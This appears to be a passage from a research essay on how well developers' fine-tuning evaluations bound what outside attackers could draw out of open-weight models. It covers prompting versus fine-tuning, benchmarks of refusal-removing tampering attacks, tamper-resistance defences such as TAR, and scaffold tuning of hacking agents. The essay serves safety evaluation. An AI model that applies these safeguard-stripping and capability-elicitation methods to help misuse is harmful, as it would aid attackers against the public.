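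Che and colleagues used a private prompt attack, which the researchers on the defending side couldn't see, to imitate a prompt that nobody has invented yet. The attack came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well as it on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also tended to beat prompting when they repeated the comparison on nine models that differed in how firmly they refused harmful requests.

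This strongly supports fine-tuning as an estimate, but supports it less strongly as a bound. A single new attack beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 models (about 8%), and many outsiders would come up with more than one new attack. The 65 models also vary less than 65 independently trained models would, because they all came from the same original model and most were successive versions from the same few training runs.

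The study also didn't test the combination that matters most here, which is a clever prompt used on an already fine-tuned model. The researchers compared the attacks with one another, so their results don't show how much the prompt would add.

Prompting did better in one comparison. On the original Llama model, which had not been through unlearning, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. The gap is small and comes from one model, and longer training might have reversed it. But we would expect it if short fine-tuning runs are very good at undoing suppression and have no special advantage when nothing has been suppressed.

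### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. The agent used an open model with 32 billion parameters, whose capabilities nobody had suppressed. It solved 58% of 36 test challenges from InterCode-CTF on a single attempt.

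They tried five improvements:

- making repeated attempts at each challenge
- allowing the agent more rounds of commands in each attempt
- having the model revise its own prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at 54 practice challenges (self-training)
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

Revising the prompt worked best. Within the eight hours, it raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Self-training raised it much less, so an evaluator who had only fine-tuned this model would have badly underestimated what the agent could do.

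Most of that gain came from making more attempts, though, rather than from revising the prompts. The researchers counted a challenge as solved if any of the revised prompts worked. After ten attempts, the agent with revised prompts had failed on an average of 6.7 of the 36 challenges, compared with about 7.0 for an agent that retried with the same prompt.

The small budget also put self-training at a disadvantage. Collecting examples, training the model and testing it used 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for at most three more attempts. An attacker who revised prompts could make 15 attempts in the same eight hours. But an attacker only has to train the model once and can then use it against any number of targets. With the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, the cost of a run this small wouldn't matter.

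The more important result for an evaluator is that longer training can hurt a model's performance when it has many attempts. Wei and colleagues had only 33 successful attempts to train on. A model that went through them five times did better than the original for every number of attempts they plotted. A model that went through them ten times did well on single attempts at the practice challenges but fell behind on both the practice and the test challenges when it had many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar. The average number of test challenges that the agent failed because it kept repeating itself rose from 0.9 to 1.8.

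The number of attempts is part of the prompting scheme, so this is a real case of the reversal in the table. The pass@k formula that OpenAI fitted to gpt-oss shows how large the effect could be. Longer training can raise p, the chance of success on one attempt, while lowering α, which falls as attempts become more alike. Suppose that light training gives p = 10% and α = 0.8, and longer training gives p = 15% and α = 0.5. The longer-trained model does better on a single attempt, but with 100 attempts it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 98% for the lightly trained model. An evaluator who chose between them by pass@1 would pick the longer-trained model and underestimate what an attacker willing to make many attempts could do.

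The evidence for the size of this effect is weak. The training examples came from the practice challenges, so the ten-pass model may have memorized some of the solutions. Even the benefit of five passes is uncertain, because in the researchers' breakdown of failures, the five-pass model failed an average of 16.8 test challenges per run, compared with 16.2 for the original. The researchers measured self-training and prompt revision separately, so the study can't show what an attacker would gain by using both.

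### Optimising prompts and weights together

Researchers have tested combining prompting with fine-tuning to improve models for ordinary purposes. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, alternated between the two on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions that required searches of Wikipedia, solving school arithmetic problems, and identifying species of iris from measurements. They optimised prompts by searching for the most useful worked examples to include, and fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers.

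The best strategy combined fine-tuning with prompt search in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. In one combination, the model initially produced too few correct answers to train on. In the other eight, searching for a better prompt after fine-tuning raised the score by between 3 and 41 points. Prompt search alone also beat fine-tuning alone in all eight, so fine-tuning with this recipe did not bound even what prompting alone could elicit.

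An evaluator's fine-tuning should be much stronger than that of Soylu and colleagues, who used LoRA instead of training all the weights and had at most 1,000 training problems per task. They acknowledge that a more powerful method might make prompt optimisation unnecessary.

Later researchers have combined stronger or more varied methods. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning on programs that call a model several times. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a neural network that generates both the prompt and the weights, on the grounds that each method has its own limits.

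Fine-tuning can beat better prompting and still fall short of what the two achieve together. In the chemistry preprint *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), fine-tuning raised the chemical validity of a model's output from 15.7% to 72.1% with a basic prompt, and from 50.3% to 97.4% with an optimised one. The fine-tuned model with the basic prompt beat the untuned model with the optimised prompt, but its score was not an upper bound, because the optimised prompt added about 25 points after fine-tuning. This is a single preprint, and a chemically valid answer can still be wrong, so the size of the gain may not carry over to harder measures.

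Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, went beyond the wording of prompts to optimise the harness, the code that controls what input a model receives, how it uses tools and when it stops (roughly the same as a scaffold). Their method alternates between training the model a little and having another AI system search for a better harness. They tested it on search questions, competition mathematics and chess puzzles, using models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

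With matched budgets, alternating between fine-tuning and harness search beat either one alone by 8 to 24 points. When the search could change only the wording of the prompts, the combined method did 4 to 13 points worse. An evaluator who varies the instructions but keeps the same tools and control code would miss that part of the gain.

They also tried finishing all of the training before starting the harness search, which is the order an evaluator would naturally follow. Alternating between the two in small steps scored 5.3 points higher on the search questions and 9.2 points higher on mathematics. It overtook the two-stage result after 29% as many attempts on the search questions and 49% as many on mathematics.

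In mathematics, searching for a better harness barely improved the original model, but the same kind of search worked after a little training. An evaluator who tried several harnesses on the released model, saw no improvement and stopped there would have missed the later gains. For the same reason, OpenAI's small gains from extra scaffolding on gpt-oss don't rule out larger gains from a scaffold and a training run adapted to each other.

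These models are far smaller than those developers worry about, and a more capable model may adapt more easily to whatever harness it gets. Kim and colleagues also report each method's best score on the test questions at any point, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

Results on larger models point the same way but are more modest. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, trained models by reinforcement learning while evolving a population of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. They compared this with the same kind of training under one fixed prompt:

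| Model and test | Training with a fixed prompt | Training with evolving prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, BeyondAIME (harder mathematics) | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, questions that require searching | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The last row uses the same model that OpenAI fine-tuned for its worst-case study. The gain there is about three of the 64 test questions, so it could easily be larger or smaller on another test. Across the four rows, the gains range from about 3 to 6 points. In the running example, the evaluator's result of 60 is 10 points below the threshold, so a gain of that size would use up between a quarter and two-thirds of the margin.

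### One model under two harnesses

The harness around a model can make a much bigger difference than this, even when the weights are fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to work out.

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that outgrow the available space. The two headline scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons. With both set to "high", the standard harness scored 54.8% and the other scored 99.9%. With both set to "low", they scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness's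 best score.

Someone who knew only the score of 62.7% would have seriously underestimated what the model could do. But the difference between the two scores doesn't show that prompting adds anything after fine-tuning, because nobody fine-tuned the model between the tests. Both scores are values of S(no further training, p) for different p. If someone trained the model on similar games in the standard harness, it might learn to take better notes and close the gap, so that the other harness no longer gave an advantage, or the gap might remain. Comparing two harnesses on the same weights can't show which would happen.

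The likely cause of the gap still matters to an evaluator. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, but the standard harness discards it after every move. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

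If that explanation is right, part of a model's score depends on how closely its use matches its training. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in one scaffold and tests it in another could therefore get a lower score, which an attacker can avoid by using the same scaffold for both.

### When absorption should hold

Fine-tuning most plausibly absorbs the gains from prompting when a model already has a skill and the prompt only has to overcome whatever suppresses it, such as refusals, unlearning or deliberate underperformance. The results on locked models and on unlearning mostly fit this, although *The Elicitation Game* found that combining methods can help even in such cases. An evaluator who fine-tunes such a model competently should therefore expect prompting to add little.

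Fine-tuning should also be able to absorb the benefit of fixed instructions that the evaluator already knows. The evaluator can collect the model's answers with a good prompt, then train it to give the same answers without that prompt. Soylu and colleagues built their training data this way, replacing the optimised prompt with a plain one. To get the benefit of a prompt that nobody has found yet, the evaluator needs good answers from another source, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

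There is much less reason to expect fine-tuning to absorb the gains from prompting when the prompting scheme gives the model something new while it works. A search tool can find a page that was never in the training data, an error message can show what is wrong with the program the model has just written, and a hundred attempts give it more chances to succeed than one. Training can't put any of this into the weights beforehand, but it can make the model better at using it. Fine-tuning may therefore make a good scaffold more useful, as Kim and colleagues found in mathematics.

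How much prompting still adds depends on the proxy task. A well-trained model probably has little to gain from a better prompt on multiple-choice biology questions, and differences in wording should add little to the spread in results among outsiders. Hacking a network takes many steps, with tools and feedback at each one, and an attacker can often try again, so the choice of scaffold remains a large source of variation even after fine-tuning. An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing the best combination of trained version and scaffold by training the model inside a strong scaffold and by testing every trained version, including those that seem weaker, with several scaffolds and numbers of attempts.

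## How far results differ between recipes and between teams

The differences between actors' scores come partly from scaffolds and partly from training recipes and the people who choose them. An evaluator needs a lead of 3.2 standard deviations to break even against 1,000 independent outsiders. That lead is about 10 points if the outsiders' scores have a standard deviation of 3, and 32 points if it is 10. Measurements of this spread are scarce because many studies publish only their best score. Most of the evidence concerns lost refusals or hacking scaffolds, not skills trained into a model.

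### Forty trials for each attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recipes by a single team. It compares nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model on either harmful examples or harmless text. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it is in use.

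For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. This came to 6,720 training runs, which was practical only because the models are small. They didn't tune the settings for the ninth attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answers are. A compliant model is little use if the attack has also made it much less capable, so they discarded trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10%. They then took the most harmful remaining trial. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack.

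This benchmark measures lost refusals. None of the attacks tried to make a model better at a dangerous task, and most made it somewhat worse overall. In 28 of the 48 pairings that the researchers examined more closely, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more. Changes in harmfulness were largely independent of changes in ability, so the spread in dangerous capabilities could be wider or narrower than the spread in this benchmark.

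Even so, the benchmark shows how much an evaluator can miss by tuning one attack carefully and ignoring the others. An earlier version of it gave both the average score over the malicious attacks and the worst case:

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct, with the Triplet defence | 0.52 | 0.87 |

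The researchers had already tuned nearly all of these attacks over 40 trials, so poor settings don't explain the difference between the columns. For the three undefended models, the worst attack scored 0.11 to 0.13 above the average one. The last row is more worrying, because Triplet, a training method meant to make refusals harder to remove, lowered the average by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. An evaluator who tried one typical attack would have thought the defence worked well, even though it would have made almost no difference to an outsider who tried the others.

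Hossain and colleagues then improved on their own results. For the later version, they changed the training data behind most of the attacks, and the lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Triplet's average advantage also shrank. With a different scoring model, the defended Llama averaged 0.70 and the undefended one 0.76. Other changes between the versions may account for part of these differences.

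### Settings and data

The appendices help show where the differences come from. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of one attack on one model, and the best scored about 0.63. Another 70 trials with a wider choice of optimisers (the algorithms that turn errors into changes to the weights) didn't improve the best score. A third set of 70 used nearly fifty times as many harmful examples, and the strongest trials reached about 0.7.

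This fits the idea that each kind of search has its own limit. More tuning within the first recipe could add little, while changing the data raised the limit. The result covers only one model and one attack, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent studies in which the content of the training data strongly affected how well malicious fine-tuning worked. Outsiders are also likely to differ most in their data. Anyone can copy a learning rate from a published paper, but a retired specialist with old laboratory notes has training examples that nobody else has.

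The formula for the expected best of many runs doesn't apply to the 40 trials, because they aren't independent draws. The search software chose each new group of settings based on earlier scores, so the spread of the trials partly reflects how quickly the search found good settings. Hossain and colleagues report the best trial in each set and show individual trials only on scatter plots, so an evaluator can learn much more about the maximum than about the standard deviation.

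Their maximum may also be too low. The researchers searched for the most harmful settings and applied the cap on lost ability only afterwards, so they may have used many of the 40 trials on settings they later had to discard. Without the cap, the most harmful settings for one attack on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 points. A search for settings that were harmful but also preserved ability might have found better ones within the cap. The researchers also measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions. A score near 40% on that many questions has a standard error of about four points, so chance determined whether some borderline settings met the cap.

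An evaluator who wants to measure the spread of results as well as the maximum should try some randomly chosen settings before starting any guided search. These trials would be less impressive, but they would show how much results vary among people who don't know in advance what works.

### Seeds and small changes of set-up

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, trained on two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed even between versions trained on the same data with the same settings, apart from the random seed. The number of passes through the data and the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, also affected the scores. The effects were often substantial, and their size depended on the model and the dataset.

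Variation between seeds makes it easy to pick the wrong recipe. Suppose recipe A averages 60 over many seeds, recipe B averages 62, and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 for both. An evaluator who runs each recipe once will score A higher about 32% of the time. Running five seeds for each recipe lowers that chance to about 15%, but it takes ten training runs. Most evaluators of large models can't afford that many, so the recipe a developer reports as strongest may be one of several good ones that scored highest by chance.

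An attacker finds it just as hard to learn which recipe is best on average, but he doesn't need to know. If one seed happens to give him a very capable model, he can save those weights and delete the others.

Scores also differ between teams because of the infrastructure they use to run a test. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic's engineers that infrastructure configuration shifts scores by about six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents at a command line. Two teams could fine-tune a model in the same way, use the same scaffold, and still publish scores six points apart because one team ran its agent on better servers. In the running example, six points is two standard deviations. This gap doesn't always correspond to a difference in danger, although an attacker with good servers would benefit from them.

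Such small changes have already affected what researchers believe about safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined defences that were supposed to survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that tampering tests are sensitive to training settings, and that a safeguard can hold against some attacks but fail against others. Hossain and colleagues cite it as a case where unreliable testing led to conclusions that other researchers later contested or overturned.

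Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers confine their claims to constrained, well-defined threat models that they have examined rigorously. This is close to the view that a bound holds only against a described attacker. They reached it by examining defences that looked durable, and found that the apparent durability depended more on how the attack was described than readers had realised. For a fine-tuning evaluation, following this advice would mean that evaluators describe their recipes as precisely as they describe the attacker, including details that seem unimportant.

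### Defences tested by their authors and by others

Research on tamper resistance includes cases in which one team published a result and another tried to beat it, which fine-tuning evaluations mostly lack. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of malicious fine-tuning. As far as they know, though, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Speaking about the field in November 2025, Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

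The two figures use different units, so the gap is smaller than it appears. A training step usually processes a batch of several examples. If the batch contains 16, then 300 steps use 4,800 examples, and "several hundred steps" and "thousands of examples" could describe the same attack. In the earlier version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues repeated the observation but gave both figures in steps, which makes the gap sound like a factor of ten or more. The true factor depends on the batch sizes in each study. Casper and colleagues themselves complain that results are hard to compare because researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute and effort.

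There is still good reason to think outside tests are tougher. Designers usually train a defence against a particular set of attacks, and Casper and colleagues note that these sets have been narrow. An outside team can look at the finished defence and choose an attack its designers left out. The designers also want the defence to succeed, so they may stop looking for new attacks once the results are good.

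A developer who fine-tunes its own model before a release is in a similar position, because a low score lets it release the model. Even if nobody cheats, a team that has tried six recipes and found nothing dangerous, with the launch in two weeks, is less likely to try a seventh than a team whose reputation depends on finding something. If so, the evaluator's attempts tend to score lower than other actors' attempts, and a calculation that treats them all as exchangeable underestimates the chance that another actor will get a higher score.

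Results can be hard to interpret, as with TAR, one of the best-known defences. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced the method, reports that adversaries can't remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attacked the weights that TAR's designers released and found them well protected. Average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. However, the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. Some of the shortfall came from answers in the wrong format, but with a more forgiving grader it still scored only 24%. Part of TAR's protection may therefore come from damage to the model.

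Hossain and colleagues also copied the TAR designers' code into their own toolkit and trained a defended model. Against five attacks taken from the original TAR work, their version averaged 0.717, compared with 0.760 without the defence. The two tests used different attacks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a reader would conclude from the first result alone that TAR nearly halves harmfulness, and from the second alone that it barely works.

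They also got mixed results when they followed other teams' published recipes. One defence gave no measurable benefit, whether they used their own version or the original code. Another ruined the model when they trained it for as long as the defence's designers had, so they trained it for only a tenth as long. A third defence worked better than reported, allowing a harmful response 7% of the time instead of 15%.

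Competent teams can even disagree about whether a general approach works. Casper and colleagues describe several studies in which filtering dangerous biology out of the training data greatly reduced what a model knew about it. But OpenAI filtered some of the data for gpt-oss and found little effect. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on implementation details that developers seldom publish.

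These results all concern safeguards, which fail as soon as somebody finds one recipe that gets around them. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an outsider can try many recipes. Raising a model's skill beyond anything its developer has seen is harder, and the gap between developers' and outsiders' results might be smaller there. There is little direct evidence either way, because there are very few chances to compare an evaluator's result with what other people later did to the same weights. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported malicious fine-tuning tests from before the release.

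### Palisade's hacking contests

Contests let many teams try the same task at once. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, held their two contests in 2025 as AI tracks within larger capture-the-flag competitions. About 400 teams took part in the first, AI vs. Humans, and about 8,000 in the second, Cyber Apocalypse. Most entrants in both were human. The best AI teams ranked in the top 5% in the first and the top 10% in the second.

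The AI entries relied mostly on prompting and scaffolding, so the results provide evidence about the prompting scheme p but almost none about the recipe f.

Petrov and Volkov report that seven AI agents in the first contest solved between 14 and 19 of the 20 challenges. Two of the seven came from Palisade itself, and one solved 19 while the other solved 14. The difference between two agents from the same organisation was therefore as large as any difference between organisations.

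Much of that range could be luck. If all seven agents had an 85% chance of solving any given challenge, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about four challenges on average, and the actual difference was five. (Luck would explain less of the range if some challenges were easy for every agent and others hard for every agent, as they probably were.) The test was also too easy to separate the leaders. According to Anthropic, Claude finished fourth among the AI teams and also solved 19 challenges. An agent twice as good as the others could have solved at most one more.

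Anthropic counts 161 teams in the field, eight of them AI teams, while Petrov and Volkov count 400. The two counts are probably based on different rules about which registered teams took part. This matters a little for the percentages, since thirtieth place is in the top 19% of 161 teams and the top 8% of 400.

The second contest was harder, and its results were very different. An outside agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while three of Palisade's own agents solved 5, 3 and 2. An organisation that relied on its in-house work would have reported a success rate of 8%, when the best available agent could solve at least 32%. A gap that large across 62 challenges is unlikely to be due to luck.

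It is less clear that the gap measures skill at elicitation. An agent can do badly because its makers spent only a few hours on it, or because it couldn't connect to the kind of system that many of the challenges used. But an evaluator's pre-release test can fail for equally ordinary reasons. Without an outside agent for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a score of 5 out of 62 reflects a weak model or a scaffold that doesn't suit the test.

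The two contests suggest that the spread between teams depends heavily on the task. Seven agents scored close together near the top on easy challenges, but one outside entry solved four times as many hard challenges as the best in-house agent. Dangerous-capability tests are usually hard by design, so the harder contest is probably the better guide, though it is a single event with a handful of AI entries.

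Human competitors also provided a baseline that in-house tests lack. Petrov and Volkov used the human teams' times to estimate that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less. A comparison with several thousand people may be as useful as the prize-winning agents to an evaluator who has to decide what score counts as dangerous.

### Contests in which teams train the same model

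A contest in which many teams train the same open weights for the same skill would match malicious fine-tuning more closely. The nearest existing example is the series of AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In the second round, entrants had to build models that could solve 50 problems of about national olympiad standard within strict limits on computing power.

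*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes how the winning team trained base models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family on a very large set of solutions that stronger models had written. The team also worked on how to choose among several candidate solutions to the same problem. For the contest, it used a 14-billion-parameter version and worked hard to make it run fast enough. The winning entry therefore combined a fine-tuning recipe with a prompting scheme, as a serious attacker would.

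The team trained models of four sizes and reports that they beat every other open-weight model of comparable size in mathematics, with one exception. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was slightly better than the largest of the four. Both groups were trying to get as much mathematical reasoning as possible out of models of about the same size, but Qwen had also developed the base models. At 32 billion parameters, at least, the best of the outsiders, a well-funded team, came close to matching the original developer but did not overtake it.

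The gap between an untouched base model and the median contest entry would show how much of the gain most competitors could get, and the gap between the median and the winner would show how much only the best team found. Leaderboards can supply both figures, but they are easy to misread. Competitors on Kaggle publish working notebooks that others copy, so a few hundred entries with similar scores may amount to one attempt with small changes. The standard deviation across the leaderboard then understates how much independent teams would differ. Entries that crashed or ran out of time inflate it. Luck also moves a middling score on a test of 50 problems by three or four problems, so the top score in a large contest tends to overstate how good the winning entry is.

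Two other studies of olympiad mathematics seem to disagree about how much a skilled team can improve a model's results. In one of them, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a procedure that has a model check and improve its own proofs, and tested it with three leading models. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the models had scored 21%, 32% and 38%, even when the best of 32 candidate solutions counted. With the procedure, each model solved five of the six. The two researchers raised the scores by far more than the difference between the weakest and strongest models, without training any of them.

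*Model Capability Dominates*, which draws on the third of the Kaggle prizes, concludes the opposite, that the model matters more than what people do with it at the time of use. Kaggle's limits on computing power may help explain the disagreement, since repeatedly checking and rewriting a proof takes a lot of it. An attacker is limited only by his budget. Later models may also do more of the checking themselves, so that a clever procedure adds less than it did in 2025. Either way, the conclusion gives little comfort about open weights, because an outsider who fine-tunes a model can change its capability as well as how he uses it.

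### Paying outsiders to try first

The spread between teams is hard to predict, but the bounties that Petrov and Volkov propose could be a way to measure it. The prizes for their two contests totalled $7,500, which is very little to pay for the chance to find out that another team's agent is four times as good as one's own. That figure leaves out some of the cost, because the organisers of the competitions had already written the challenges and attracted thousands of human teams, and the AI teams covered their own labour costs. A fine-tuning contest would cost more, because each entrant would need computing power for training as well as for testing.

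The benefit of a contest depends on who enters. The start-ups that turned down Palisade's invitation may have had better agents than the teams that took part, and a company whose method is worth millions has no reason to reveal it for a share of $7,500. Criminals and intelligence services won't enter, and the teams that do work for only a few days or weeks. The best score is therefore still a lower bound on what outsiders can do, though usually a better one than the evaluator's result alone.

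Winning its own contest shouldn't reassure an evaluator much. If it entered its best model against six outside teams and all seven were equally good, it would still come first one time in seven. By the formula for exchangeable attempts, there would then be a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 further teams of the same quality would beat the best of the first seven. Only a win by a wide margin, or against a large field, would be good evidence that the evaluator is much better than other teams.

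A developer can hold an open contest in hacking exercises because people already do these for fun, but it can't invite the public to train a model to help with pathogens. The test questions might be hazardous, and a winning entry would be a set of dangerous weights with instructions for producing them. If the developer restricts the contest to vetted specialists under contract, it loses much of the variety that is the reason for holding an open one. A few invited biosecurity groups probably know one another, read the same papers and share the same blind spots.

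Access is also a problem, because entrants need to fine-tune the model before the developer has decided whether to release it, and the developer can't take the weights back once a hundred teams have them. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer widens access step by step and watches for trouble before it publishes the weights. One stage they mention is a fine-tuning service. A contest could run there, and the developer could inspect every entry. But the developer would choose which training methods the service offers, so an outsider with a new method would have to wait for the weights. A real attacker would also wait, because he gains nothing by showing the developer his best idea early.

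A contest on an older model avoids several of these difficulties. The model's weights are already public and the task can be harmless, such as finding errors in ordinary chemistry protocols, so nothing new leaks. The contest could measure how far the evaluator stands above or below a typical team, and how widely the teams vary. It wouldn't measure how capable the developer's new model is, but the developer could use these two numbers to set a margin for that model.

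Suppose the evaluator scores 62 in such a contest, and 30 outside teams average 55 with a standard deviation of 4. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 independent teams would average 68, six points more than the evaluator. A developer whose new model scores 60 after fine-tuning should then allow for outsiders reaching about 66, which is still below a danger threshold of 70. But with only 30 teams, the standard deviation is uncertain, between about 3.2 and 5.4, and that alone means the necessary margin could be anywhere from 3 to 10 points. With a margin of 10, outsiders could reach the threshold. The developer would also have to assume that teams vary as much on the dangerous task as on the harmless one, and as much with the new model as with the old.

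## Whether the best result reaches people who would misuse it, and whether it keeps rising

The best version of the model that any outsider makes can do harm only if someone who would misuse it either makes it or picks it out from all the others and gets access to it. Its maker could be a hobbyist who never tries it on a dangerous task and deletes the files a month later. A developer who adds a margin of 6 or 10 points to guard against the best score that any outsider reaches may therefore be guarding against the wrong score.

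In the running example, 1,000 outsiders average 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and the expected best score is 69.7. Suppose five of the outsiders are malicious and everyone keeps their work private. Then only the best of those five matters, and its expected score is 63.5. If everyone publishes their weights and the five can tell which version is best, the best version they can use has an expected score of 69.7. If they can't tell the versions apart, publication doesn't help them, because the best of five versions picked at random also averages 63.5.

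Between these extremes, the result depends on how good their test is. If test scores correlate at r with real ability and both are normally distributed, the version with the highest score has an expected ability of 60 + 9.7r. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 64.9, not much better than what the five would have made on their own.

### Good versions that few people download

People often fail to find the best version of an open model. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports tests of more than 2,000 versions of four open models that users had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face, which hosts over two million models. The tests covered harmless skills such as school mathematics and coding. For each of the four models, some rarely downloaded versions beat all the popular ones. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, one raised the mathematics score from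 83.2% to 96.0%. The makers of some top versions may have trained them on the benchmark's own questions, which would inflate these scores.

Overall, the best official version ranked between 30th and 62nd in its family. A version picked at random usually did much worse than the official one (58.8% against 71.6% in one family), so most fine-tuning by outsiders had not improved the models at these tasks. The few very good versions were hard to notice. Over 90% had no documentation of the skill they were good at, and 0.0015% of the models on the site account for 95% of downloads.

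*Learning From the Best* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links. It didn't compare how well the models perform, so it can't show that users overlook quality.

A dangerous version might not go unnoticed online for years, because Kahana and colleagues also found a way to search the versions with few questions. They gave every version the same few questions, dropped all but the best 100, and used the remaining questions on those. With an average of 50 questions per version, compared with 2,500 in a full test, the search picked one that ranked, on average, between second and fourth in its family. Someone looking for the best version at a dangerous task could do the same if they had questions on it and a way to mark the answers.

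### Tasks where success is easy to check

Wei and colleagues point out that a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, because success means gaining access or recovering hidden information. He can therefore rank different versions of a model without understanding how any of them works. Success can also pay well, which gives him a reason to keep testing.

Laboratory biology gives no such quick signal. Somebody has to carry out a written procedure to find out whether it works, and that can take weeks. If it fails, the cause could be the procedure, the materials or the person's technique. An expert might spot a bad procedure by reading it, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

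Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, and an attacker asks it for 20 answers. The chance that at least one is correct, known as the pass@20 score, is 88%. An attacker who can check every answer will find a correct one whenever there is one, while an attacker who can't check any has to pick at random and will be right 10% of the time. If an attacker can recognise half of the wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, an answer that passes the check is correct only 18% of the time, so the pass@20 score would greatly overstate what that attacker could do.

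Evaluators have trouble checking such answers too. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) graded written answers about chemical weapons. They planted mistakes in good answers to see whether their graders would lower the score. A checklist of technical keywords caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and a leading AI model that compared the answers with reference answers caught 50.9%. When human experts chose the better of two answers, the AI grader agreed with them 88% of the time. The checklist agreed 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

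An attacker also needs to be able to try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to his own computer, from those where his actions have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. If he can reset the environment, he can keep every success and ignore the failures, so the best of many attempts is the right measure. Otherwise he may get only one chance, and the success rate on a single attempt matters more. But an attacker can sometimes build a copy of the target and practise on that first.

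The best result across actors is therefore close to the right measure for hacking tasks that an attacker can check and repeat. For laboratory biology, it overstates what most people could get from a model, unless someone does the checking for them. One capable biologist could remove much of the difficulty by testing several versions of the model and recommending the best to people who trusted him.

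### A laboratory trial with beginners

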